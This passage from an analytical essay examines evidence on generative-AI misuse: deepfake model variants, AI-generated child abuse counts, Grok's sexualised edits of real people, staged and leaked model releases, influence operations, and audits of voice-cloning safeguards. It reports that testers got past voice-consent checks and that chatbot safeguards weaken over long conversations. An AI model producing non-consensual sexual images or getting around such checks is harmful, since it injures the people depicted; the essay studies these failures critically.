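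Low shares are also hard to measure. If 0.1 per cent of uses are misuse, and a developer's software catches nine in ten of them but wrongly flags one innocent use in a thousand, it will flag 0.09 per cent of all uses correctly and almost 0.1 per cent wrongly. The developer would then report nearly twice the true share. A weaker detector with no false alarms would understate it. OpenAI warned that conversations this rare are difficult to detect, and that small changes in method can change the estimates considerably.

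How small would be small enough? Take the simplest case, in which a release adds uses of the same kind as before. Each use is worth *b*, safeguards let through a fraction *f* of attempted misuses, and each success does harm *h*. The release does more good than harm only if the misuse share *s* satisfies

$$s < \frac{b}{f \times h}$$

With the invented figures from the first section, the break-even share is 0.4 per cent when each successful misuse does 500 dollars of damage, and 0.04 per cent when it does 5,000. The example's actual share of 0.1 per cent lies between the two, which is why the net effect changed sign. A misuse share of one per cent, the sort of figure people offer as reassurance, would fail both tests. The dollar values are made up, so this proves nothing about any real tool, but it does show that "small" has no meaning until somebody says how bad the average misuse is. (Whether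 harm to a person who never consented belongs in such a sum at all is a matter for a later section.)

### Almost 35,000 model variants for making deepfakes

Nobody has a log of how open-weight models are used, so researchers have to look for indirect evidence. One source is the sites where people share variants, which are copies of a model trained further to do one thing well, such as reproduce a drawing style or a particular person's face. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) examined the variants on two of the largest such sites, Civitai and Hugging Face. They used only names, descriptions, tags and usage figures, and for ethical reasons generated no images.

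They began with Civitai, where uploaders label their own work, and collected the record of every variant tagged "Celebrity". The tag almost always meant that the variant was made to produce photorealistic pictures of one real person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these variants, with 14,908,183 downloads in total. The first appeared in November 2022, the month of Mostaque's podcast interview. In December 2024 alone, people uploaded almost 2,400.

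The tag covers more people than its name suggests. More than a thousand of the variants also carried an Instagram tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. Of the hundred most popular variants, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two a mixed group. Most depicted film and television actors or musicians, and 14 depicted performers in pornography.

For a closer look, Hawkins and colleagues took 15,349 variants of two families of open-weights image generators from both sites: Stable Diffusion, and Flux, which a company called Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. They left out variants that hardly anyone used. They then read the names and descriptions and decided by hand whether each variant was for depicting an identifiable person. They found 810 such variants of Stable Diffusion, 7.3 per cent of the total, and 1,271 of Flux, or 29 per cent. Of these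 2,081 deepfake variants, 96 per cent depicted women. (The paper prints a total of 2,083, but its rows add up to two fewer.)

The shares vary enormously with the site and the model:

| Model and site | Deepfake variants as a share of variants examined | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 0.28% | 0.05% |
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 11% | 8.5% |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 14.5% | 3.3% |
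| Flux, Civitai | 35% | 21% |

(Hugging Face counts downloads by the month and Civitai over a variant's lifetime, so the two sites' download shares are only roughly comparable.)

The share of deepfakes among Stable Diffusion variants was about forty times higher on one site than on the other. On Civitai, the share was three times higher for Flux than for Stable Diffusion, and by December 2024 it had reached 44 per cent of the Flux variants the researchers examined. These differences fit poorly with the idea that misuse comes from a fixed percentage of unpleasant people. They arise partly because people who want deepfakes go where they can find them. But people also respond to what a tool makes easy and what a host allows, and companies decide both.

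Hugging Face forbids content that shows people without their explicit consent. Civitai forbids suggestive portrayals of real people, but its rules concern the pictures shown on the site and do not clearly cover a variant that could produce such pictures later. None of the descriptions Hawkins and colleagues examined mentioned the depicted person's consent.

Some of these variants may not be misuse, since someone could use a variant of a film star for parody or fan art. Only 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" variants carried the tag "sexy", and 0.2 per cent or fewer carried "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). But explicit labels invite removal, and the researchers suspect that uploaders avoid them. A person who counts only sexual images as misuse and trusts the labels would put the share far below 29 per cent. Someone who thinks that nobody should make a photorealistic variant of another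 person without asking would accept the whole figure. Much of the disagreement about whether misuse is "rare" is about how to define it.

Neither reading gives the share of all uses, because a download may lead to no images or to thousands, and most people who use Stable Diffusion for landscapes never need a variant. Stable Diffusion's misuse share could therefore be much lower than 7.3 per cent. However, the counts miss variants that people keep private or swap in closed groups.

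The "Celebrity" variants came from 2,804 accounts, about half of which uploaded just one. A single account, 0.04 per cent of the uploaders, uploaded 975, or 2.8 per cent of the variants. Money seems to have been a minor motive, since tips for all the deepfake variants together came to roughly 1,500 dollars. So a developer could be right that only a few of its users are malicious, and those few could still supply variants to everyone else.

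*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a count by Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, in which 34 services for making intimate images without consent drew over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Visitors are not necessarily customers, and the same person may have visited several services. Even so, the count is evidence that demand was not limited to the few weird people expected to want such images.

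Kamachee and colleagues also looked at which open-weights video generators people use for sexual content. On Reddit, one family of models accounted for 40 per cent of search results in three sexual forums, against 16 per cent in three general ones. On Civitai, the same family accounted for 94 per cent of the sexual videos, but that share is misleading on its own because the family also accounted for 91 per cent of the other videos. The researchers treat sexual content in general as a stand-in for content made without consent, since nobody can tell the two apart in a search result.

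### The 2019 count of deepfake videos

Many discussions of deepfakes cite an older figure of 96 per cent, which is a share of the deepfake videos found online, not of all uses of generative tools. *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), by Deeptrace, a Dutch company that sold detection software, counted 14,678 such videos, nearly twice as many as the company had found some months before. Non-consensual pornography made up 96 per cent of them, and the four largest websites devoted to it had more than 134 million views.

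Hawkins and colleagues found that 96 per cent of deepfake model variants depict women, and Deeptrace found that 96 per cent of published deepfake videos were pornographic. The figures match by coincidence. Hawkins and colleagues' figure includes variants for making decent pictures, and Deeptrace's does not cover tools.

Deeptrace's count did not measure how much of the use of face-swapping software was misuse. It could not include face swaps that people never posted or only sent to a friend, and it probably missed a larger share of the harmless videos that people did post than of the pornographic ones. A website devoted to pornographic deepfakes gathers thousands of labeled videos in one place, whereas a comic clip on a social network may not be identified as a deepfake. This difference would raise pornography's percentage of the count.

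The pornographic share in those years could also have been well under 96 per cent if measured by views instead of number of videos. DeepFaceLab's developers reported more than 100 million views for videos made with the face-swapping program, many of them entertainment. That total is similar in size to the view count for the pornographic videos, though the two cover different tools and dates and may overlap.

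None of this supports developers' predictions that misuse would be rare. By 2019, at least 14,000 pornographic videos online showed people who had not agreed to appear in them, and that number matters whatever share of total use it represents.

### Images of child sexual abuse

In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds images of child sexual abuse and has them taken down, examined one dark web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts picked out the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 of them broke UK law as depictions of child sexual abuse. Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion*, a review of the model by an American children's charity, states that people used it to create lifelike images of this kind and sold them online.

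In January 2026 the foundation reported a rise in video as well. It had found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Kamachee and colleagues repeat the foundation's figure of a 26,362 per cent increase, which is correct but not very useful, because almost any increase from 13 looks enormous as a percentage. The number of videos and their severity are more informative. The analysts placed 65 per cent of the videos in the gravest category under UK law, and some showed real children whom the analysts could recognise.

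In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Kamachee and colleagues add that some of these reports concern material other than generated images, such as guides to grooming children that people wrote with a text generator. Reports also rise when companies look harder or moderators learn what to look for, which may explain some of the growth. The foundation's count of videos is more reliable because an analyst has watched each one, but its analysts can only assess what they find.

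These counts cannot be converted into a misuse share, and such a share would probably not be worth calculating. For scale, Civitai reported 600 million downloads of images and videos from its site in 2024, and 3,440 is 0.0006 per cent of that. A developer who quoted such a percentage would be accurate but would persuade no one that the problem was small, because the severity of the misuse matters far more than its share of use.

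### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

Outsiders can usually see either a tool's abusive output or its total output. For about two weeks, they could see a good part of both for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Grok answers people on the social network X, which xAI then owned. In late December 2025, users discovered that they could reply to a photograph and have Grok redraw the person in it, and many asked it to show women in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly, so researchers could collect and count them.

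Three groups did so, with different methods:

- AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53 per cent contained people in minimal clothing, most of whom appeared to be women, and that about 2 per cent showed people who looked 18 or younger.
- *The New York Times* counted 4.4 million images over nine days and estimated that at least 41 per cent, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.
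- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It classified 65 per cent as sexualised pictures of people and scaled this up to about 3 million.

In the last sample, 101 images appeared to be sexualised pictures of children. Each sampled image stood for about 230 others, which gives the widely reported estimate of 23,000. Because the estimate rests on only 101 cases, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The estimate for adults is proportionally much more precise, with a sampling error of about 30,000 in either direction.

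The larger uncertainties are in the definitions. The center counted photorealistic people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes as sexualised. It did not examine the requests that produced the pictures, so it could not tell an edited photograph of a real woman from a picture of an invented one, or say who had consented. Some people had asked for altered pictures of themselves. These limits, along with the different dates and the newspaper's narrower question, account for some of the gap between 41 and 65 per cent. They also mean that neither figure is the share of images that wronged someone. Still, only a very generous allowance for consent would reduce either figure to a small share.

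Musk wrote in mid-January that he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok. The center's estimate covered sexualised images, which need not show nudity, so it does not strictly conflict with his statement. On 9 January X made image generation in its replies available only to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced measures to stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and to block such pictures where they are illegal.

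Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British media regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, California's attorney general announced one into xAI on 14 January, and the European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January. Opening an investigation is not a finding against a company, and none of these steps established how many of the images were unlawful.

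The relevant total for judging the share of misuse is the number of uses of the feature whose release is in question. The 4.6 million images are a fraction of what people did with Grok, since most of its users were presumably asking questions and the count excludes pictures made privately in its app. The share of misuse would be smaller if it were measured against every conversation with the chatbot. But by that measure, a developer that adds an image editor to a popular chatbot could make almost any level of abuse look small by counting the chatbot's other uses.

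### What outsiders can judge without the developer's totals

Checking a claim about the share of misuse requires knowing both the amount of misuse and the total amount of use, and for a hosted service the company normally holds both numbers. Outsiders therefore cannot judge ElevenLabs' statements of 2023 and 2024. They may well be true, since audiobooks and film dubbing are big uses of synthetic speech, and 99 per cent is not an outlandish guess. But the figure was the company's own, and the company did not define misuse or explain how it looked for it.

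With open weights the developer doesn't have the numbers either, so no one can judge Mostaque's remark about a percentage of people now, and probably no one ever will. His November 2022 remark about 4chan was more specific. He cited ten quiet weeks as a reason to think the fears were exaggerated. As a forecast, this failed. Within a year the Internet Watch Foundation was assessing thousands of criminal images from a single forum, and deepfake variants, many built on his company's model, were spreading on Civitai.

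When people use a tool in public, outsiders can estimate the share of misuse by drawing a sample. An early example is *DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of 14 million images and the written requests behind them, which researchers gathered from the chat server where Stability AI let people try its model. More than 65,000 of the images (about 0.5 per cent) came from requests that named Donald Trump, and more than 48,000 (about 0.3 per cent) from requests that named Joe Biden. Most of these images were presumably jokes. The researchers also found requests that put female celebrities in sexual situations, which could amount to non-consensual pornography, and requests for images that would illustrate a conspiracy theory about vaccines.

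A sample like that probably understates misuse, since anyone with something to hide could download the model and use it privately. But embarrassment does not reliably deter misuse, as Grok's users made their requests publicly, under photographs of the women concerned. By all three estimates, misuse was not a small share of Grok's image replies in those weeks, unless most of the people pictured had agreed to the images.

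Counts are easier to check than shares. The 34,439 variants, the 3,440 videos and Deeptrace's 14,678 are all minimums that could be established without a company's permission, and such counts can disprove a developer's promise that there will be few victims. Most outsiders cannot check a prediction that abusers will be a small share of a very large number of users, and even if it came true, it would be little comfort to the people in the pictures.

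## The claim that safeguards and gradual release will limit misuse

A developer can accept that some users will mean harm and still argue for release because it expects to block most of their attempts. This claim is easier to test than claims that the public will be wary or that users will behave well. For example, anyone can ask a voice cloner for a politician's voice and see whether it refuses.

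Developers have tried to limit misuse by releasing models in stages, giving access only to approved people, filtering what a tool will make, and checking whose voice a customer is copying. Few of these safeguards have been properly tested.

### Nine months of holding back GPT-2

OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The company had trained it on eight million web pages to predict the next word, and it could plausibly continue an opening passage for a page or more, though a good result usually took a few tries. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI withheld this version because of "concerns about malicious applications" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019) and published one about a twelfth of the size. It feared that people would use such systems to write misleading news articles, impersonate others,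 and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing.

OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce its model. It hoped that holding the model back would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to talk, but it never claimed that this would prevent misuse. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right.

In May 2019 OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, in August one with 774 million, and on 5 November the full model. Between releases it watched for misuse, checked whether other groups had built equivalents, and gave the unreleased versions to research partners. According to OpenAI, partners at Cornell University found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from *The New York Times*. Partners at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further and got it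 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but the company had estimated that an effective detector would need 99.9 per cent or more.

OpenAI released the next version each time. In November it explained that the last step added little, because readers gave the full model 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the 774-million-parameter version, already public, 6.72. The release of that version in August had brought a larger increase, from 6.07. A developer that compares each version only with the one before it can justify almost any total increase if the steps are small enough. The developer needs to set a limit before a staged release starts, and OpenAI did not name one.

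### "No strong evidence of misuse so far"

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had not seen anyone do so. OpenAI's report was probably true, but it is weak evidence that gradual release limits misuse.

One reason is that only OpenAI and its partners had the version OpenAI feared most during those nine months. The public had the second-largest version for eleven weeks. OpenAI had written in May that the misuse risk of the 355-million-parameter version was substantially lower than that of the full model, so it should have expected little misuse of the small versions either way.

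The other reason is that OpenAI had almost no means of looking, since people ran GPT-2 on their own computers. The value of silence depends on the chance *d* that OpenAI would have noticed misuse if it was going on. If P is the probability one gave to misuse beforehand, the probability after hearing nothing is

$$P_{\text{after}} = \frac{P(1-d)}{P(1-d) + (1-P)}$$

If the initial estimate of the probability that GPT-2 was being misused was 50 per cent, and OpenAI had a 10 per cent chance of noticing misuse, then nine months without detecting any should lower the estimate to 47 per cent. If OpenAI had a 90 per cent chance of noticing, the estimate should fall to 9 per cent. OpenAI conceded that it could not "be aware of all threats", which puts its chance of noticing nearer to 10 per cent.

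Even a company that logs how people use its tools can take a long time to find an influence campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to promote a fake research institute. They registered the institute's website in February 2025, and OpenAI exposed them in August 2026.

Staged release had some successes. As of August 2019, nobody had publicly released a language model as large as the full GPT-2, although OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Allen Institute for AI adopted similar release schedules for their own models. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, argued in the same article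 that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is a flawed example of gradual release limiting misuse. OpenAI wrote in August 2019 that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plans, but monitoring that can barely detect misuse will nearly always find little of it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a partial remedy: independent audits during a staged release, with a neutral board to choose who gets early access. OpenAI had chosen its own partners, and auditors chosen by a developer may fear losing access if they publish something unflattering.

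### What people did with language models

In June 2020, OpenAI began offering GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only through its own servers, so it could now see what people asked for. The company's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that it had stopped hundreds of people who tried to misuse GPT-3, and that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". Its examples were advertisements for dubious medical products and role play of racist fantasies, which OpenAI had not planned much for.

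The same account contains one of the few published measurements a company has made of its own safeguard. OpenAI limited the length of text that GPT-3 would produce because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to suspect that the greater danger was short comments that make misleading posts look popular.

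The mass-produced disinformation forecast in 2019 did arrive. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, counted 49 sites filled with unsupervised AI-written articles in May 2023 and 1,271 two years later. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude, the company's language model. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fabricated news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages for clients Anthropic could not identify. One man in Bangladesh produced at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 invented stories for livestreams aimed at rural viewers.

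Few real people seem to have paid attention to these influence campaigns. Researchers grade them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One, for material that stays within a single community on one platform, to Six. Anthropic put the French network at Two and a set of fake grassroots posts in Kenya at One. The operation it rated Four supplied a radio station in the Central African Republic that broadcast daily, so it already had listeners. The Russian institute's campaign, which OpenAI reported, reached the lower end of Three. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found no evidence that two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, had reached a wider public.

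In October of that year, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that did better, a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that invented journalists. They scored 4 and 5, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, notes that they were the first high-impact campaigns OpenAI had reported. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), false stories that the operators planted in established news outlets appeared to reach more people than their fake social media accounts did. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the Russian front's published research came from local employees rather than AI, and that these employees apparently did not know whom they worked for.

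The 2019 forecast was therefore right about the production of text but overestimated its effect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the clearest evidence. Of the posts that one operation generated in a single batch, some drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none, probably because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular. A safeguard that stops a language model from writing propaganda blocks a part of the work that was already easy.

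It may not even stop the campaign. The same report describes a ChatGPT user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked for help planning a covert operation against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without the model's help. The wider effort employed at least hundreds of staff and used AI models that ran on its own machines.

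Misuse remains a concern because experiments show that AI-written text can persuade and deceive people about as well as human-written text. In *PNAS Nexus* in 2024, Goldstein and colleagues reported an experiment with more than 8,000 Americans. About 24 per cent of those who read no propaganda agreed with its claims, compared with 47 per cent of those who read real foreign propaganda and 44 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version. In a small phishing trial that Heiding and colleagues published the same year, 54 per cent of people clicked the link in messages that an AI system had written and sent, the same rate as for messages from human experts, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary spam.

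Fraud fits the forecast better. One group, probably in Cambodia, used OpenAI's models to pose as a dating agency for young Indonesian men, and OpenAI thought it was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggested they were taking in thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI could not verify.

The 2019 list omitted two kinds of serious harm: computer intrusion and harm to the user. Anthropic's report describes an intrusion in which more than a terabyte of data was stolen from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

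### Lawsuits over chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after months of conversation with one of its characters. A federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the case in May 2025, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. The settlement does not establish what caused his death. By then the company had stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, a restriction it introduced after the lawsuits.

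The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the company's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but the conversations continued. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times. If both statements are right, the software detected the risk and ChatGPT gave the recommended advice, but these safeguards still did not protect him.

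OpenAI acknowledged in the month of the lawsuit that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, because the effects of safety training may weaken as the exchange grows. Published refusal rates may not reflect this, since developers mostly test models with single requests or short exchanges. The people in these lawsuits had talked to chatbots for months.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied, deciding case by case. It said it was limiting the licence to research in order to prevent misuse. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights.

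This safeguard depended on every recipient keeping the files private. If each of *n* recipients has a small independent chance *p* of leaking them, the chance that they get out is

$$P(\text{leak}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If one person in a thousand would leak a model, giving it to 100 people carries about a 10 per cent risk of a leak. The risk is 63 per cent for 1,000 people and over 99 per cent for 5,000. Meta later reported receiving more than 100,000 requests for access to LLaMA. OpenAI had shared the full GPT-2 with a handful of partners, and it did not leak. A leak was unlikely with so few people, so this is little evidence about whether the same arrangement would work on a larger scale.

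Meta asked websites to take down copies of the leaked weights, and defended its approach as a balance between responsibility and openness. US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to the company in June to criticise how little it had done to prevent the leak, but by then the weights had spread widely. Enthusiasts ran the smaller models on laptops within weeks. Researchers at Stanford University, who had access, turned the smallest into a chatbot called Alpaca for under 600 dollars, then closed the public demonstration, citing its cost and their inadequate content filters.

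Nobody has measured how much misuse came from the leak, and the chance to do so was brief because in July 2023 Meta released the successor, Llama 2, to almost anyone who would accept its licence. The narrower promise that only approved researchers would have LLaMA can be judged, and it failed within days.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 gradually. It gave access to a few hundred people in April 2022, added up to a thousand users a week in May, invited a million people from its waiting list in July, and opened the tool to everyone on 28 September. It kept the model on its own servers, where filters blocked requests for sexual, violent or political pictures. At first, users could not share realistic faces.

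Unlike GPT-2's stages, these produced data. OpenAI reported in May that people had made more than three million images. Its checks had flagged fewer than 0.05 per cent of those that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of the flagged ones as violations. Even if people had shared all three million, that would be at most 450 confirmed violations. The number is low, but it includes only violations that the checks caught, among users whom OpenAI had picked or admitted in small batches. That group probably included few people who wanted to harass an ex-partner, for example, because they wouldn't usually wait months for access.

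Stability AI's Stable Diffusion went the other way. Its weights were open to everyone, and users could remove the filter that came with it.

In November 2022 Stability AI moved its safeguard from the software around the model to the training data, removing most of the sexual images for version 2. It reasoned that a model trained on very little nudity could not draw it well. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota et al., 2023) tested this with 4,703 prompts from a standard collection that tends to produce inappropriate images. An automatic detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2. The change roughly halved the rate, from 17 per cent of prompts to 9 per cent.

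A reduction of half is a real effect, but it falls far short of containment. The filtering also had side effects. Users complained that version 2 drew people badly, and in December Stability AI loosened the filter for version 2.1, saying that the earlier filter had removed too many harmless pictures of people. Earlier, when OpenAI filtered DALL-E 2's training data, captions with "woman" fell by 14 per cent and captions with "man" by only 6, which skewed whom the model would draw until OpenAI corrected for it.

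The new version had limited effect mainly because nobody had to use it. Stability AI could not withdraw the earlier versions, and many people kept them. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the public image collection used to train the early versions, included links to at least a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. He urged hosts to stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safeguards. Runway, which had published version 1.5, deleted it from Hugging Face in August 2024, nearly two years after release, but copies were still easy to find.

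Filters on hosted tools also fail. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew about 47 million views before the site removed it. The news site 404 Media traced the images to a group that had been making such pictures with Microsoft's hosted tool Designer. Microsoft then tightened the tool's safeguards. The change reached every user at once, which publishers of open weights cannot achieve, but it came after the images had spread worldwide. X likewise restricted Grok in January 2026 only after it had generated millions of sexualized images.

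### Consent checks for cloned voices

After the abuse in its first week, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs restricted cloning to paying subscribers, which gave it a payment record for each customer. Later in 2023 it published a tool for recognising audio generated with its software. For its most polished clones, it asks the speaker to read a text aloud. For the quick version, made from a short recording, customers only had to tick a box saying they had the right to use the voice.

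These safeguards did not stop the January 2024 call to New Hampshire voters that imitated President Biden. Paul Carpenter, who made the imitation, told NBC News that it took him less than twenty minutes and cost a dollar. The subscription's payment record helped identify the account afterwards, and ElevenLabs closed it once Pindrop had traced the audio, but voters had already heard the message.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the call. He said that he had wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI, which makes him an unexpected believer in the awareness argument. The law dealt with the affair unevenly:

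- In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, ruled that existing limits on robocalls with artificial voices cover AI-generated ones.
- It fined Kramer six million dollars that September. Lingo Telecom, which had carried calls, had agreed in August to pay one million.
- New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of every charge.

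None of the penalties fell on the company whose software made the voice.

In May 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested the safeguards on six voice-cloning tools. Its researchers tried to make each tool produce five false statements about elections in the voice of each of eight politicians from Britain, the United States and the European Union. They got a convincing clip in 193 of the 240 combinations, or 80 per cent. Three of the tools asked for a fresh sample of the speaker's voice, and the researchers got past that requirement too.

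Speechify and PlayHT produced convincing fakes in all 40 of their runs. ElevenLabs did best because it had a list of forbidden voices and refused to clone the American and British politicians, though it accepted those from the European Union. Someone who knows which tools are weakest can choose them, so the 100 per cent rate for Speechify and PlayHT matters more than the average. A list of forbidden voices also does not protect ordinary people, such as an accountant whose voice a fraudster takes from a wedding video.

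In March 2025, the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports examined how well voice-cloning products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify protected ordinary people. All except Descript and Resemble AI lacked a technical means of confirming that a speaker had agreed to be cloned. Researchers could clone a voice from publicly available audio after ticking a box or making a similar declaration. A slightly different group of four companies required only a name or an email address to open an account.

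Descript's check descends from Lyrebird's, which had users read sentences aloud. In 2024 the center counted it among the requirements it could get around, while in 2025 Consumer Reports credited it with making misuse harder. Both audits can be right, because a check may deter a casual impersonator but only delay a researcher determined to defeat it.

The market has changed since those audits. Meta bought the company behind PlayHT in 2025, and Tennessee made it unlawful in 2024 to imitate a person's voice with AI without permission. More importantly, nobody now needs a company's service to clone a voice. The Bangla voice cloner and T5Gemma-TTS, both from 2026, have open weights and can copy a speaker's voice from a short recording. If all six companies in the Consumer Reports review had immediately adopted strict checks, they would have hindered careless users and opportunists, but people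 with some technical skill could have used other tools.

### Safeguards with a measured effect

The table lists safeguards for which someone has published a result, however thin.

| Safeguard | What anyone has measured | Verdict on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing GPT-2 in steps | Almost nothing that misuse would have changed | Cannot be judged |
| Giving LLaMA only to approved researchers | Weights public after about a week | Failed |
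| Limiting the length of GPT-3's text | Little effect on rule-breaking | Failed |
| Admitting DALL-E 2's users gradually | Very few confirmed violations, by OpenAI's own count | Held for the early users, unknown for later ones |
| Removing sexual images from Stable Diffusion 2's training data | Nudity on test requests roughly halved | Partly held |
| Forbidding certain politicians' voices at ElevenLabs | Blocked the American and British ones tested | Partly held |
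| A ticked box for consent | Researchers cloned voices without permission | Failed |
| Monitoring and closing accounts | Operations caught, never the number missed | Cannot be judged |

The fourth and last rows rely on companies' own reports. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable it found, not typical misuse, and that it cannot track an influence operation once the material leaves its platform. The number of accounts a company bans doesn't show what share of misusers it catches. To estimate that share, a company could hire outsiders to attempt misuse without warning the monitoring team, then publish how many the team caught.

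The table omits watermarks and licence terms, the safeguards that release papers mention most often, because the papers describe them without testing whether they prevent harm. The Bangla cloner's watermark may survive well enough for an expert to identify a clip, but someone who hears the cloned voice over the telephone has no tool to detect it.

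## The claim that someone else would have released it anyway

Developers who publish code or weights know that users can remove any safeguard they add. Many of them instead defend release by arguing that somebody else would have built the same tool, so withholding it would have protected nobody.

Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) recorded this reasoning in detail in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*. They interviewed eleven people who developed, moderated or used a free face-swapping program. The project began as a copy of a script that an anonymous user posted on Reddit. New leaders rewrote it, and its chat server often had more than 500 people online at once. The researchers chose the project because its leaders had taken a public stand on ethics. A statement on the project's page listed the benefits of release, including art, political commentary and learning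 about AI, and said the leaders refused to support non-consensual or unethical uses. The leaders also banned people who asked for help with pornography.

Three beliefs shaped what these people thought they could do about abuse. One was that users of free software may run it for any purpose, which the free software movement calls Freedom 0. The project's licence guarantees this right, and one leader lamented that it left him with no control over abusers. Widder and colleagues point out that he had helped choose the licence.

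Some contributors also believed that tools are neutral. One said that nobody blames the paint manufacturer for an offensive painting, and others made the same comparison with Photoshop as Lyrebird's founder. But another participant thought that most people who want abusive pornography care only about the result, so a restriction built into the program would stop many of them even if a good programmer could remove it. The leaders had discussed a filter and a watermark but decided against both because they expected someone to copy the code, remove the limits, and draw users to a version with no moderators.

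The last belief was that the technology would arrive whatever any one person did. One leader said he had known that such software would appear "whether or not I participated". Someone had probably used the program to try to influence an election, and he thought that person would otherwise have used another app. Other apps were available, including DeepFaceLab, which was also free to download.

The interviews covered eleven volunteers from one unusually conscientious project, so they can't show how common these beliefs are. They do show the kind of conduct the beliefs excuse. One leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were making pornography with the program, and he overlooked it because the reports helped him improve the software. The leaders were also proud of having opened a difficult technique to ordinary people, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that the project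 made no difference to abusers.

### What the argument costs the person who makes it

Stated carefully, the premise is that an equally capable tool would have reached the same people, on similar terms, soon afterwards. Suppose the wait would have been *T* months, and that the tool does *b* of good and *h* of harm in each month. The release then adds only what happens during the wait:

$$\text{Net effect} = (b - h) \times T$$

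The sooner a rival would have released a similar tool, the less benefit and harm a developer causes by releasing first, but both shrink in the same proportion. If a tool does more harm than good, releasing it three months before a rival still does more harm than good. The argument can therefore reduce a developer's responsibility for a bad release, but it can't show that the release did more good than harm.

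Developers can make a release look better by discounting only the harm. The first section's invented voice cloner, at its worse setting, adds 2 million dollars of benefit and 5 million of harm in a year. If a rival was three months away, the release adds only 0.5 million of benefit and 1.25 million of harm, a net loss of 0.75 million. A developer who counts the whole year's benefit but only three months of harm reports a gain of 0.75 million.

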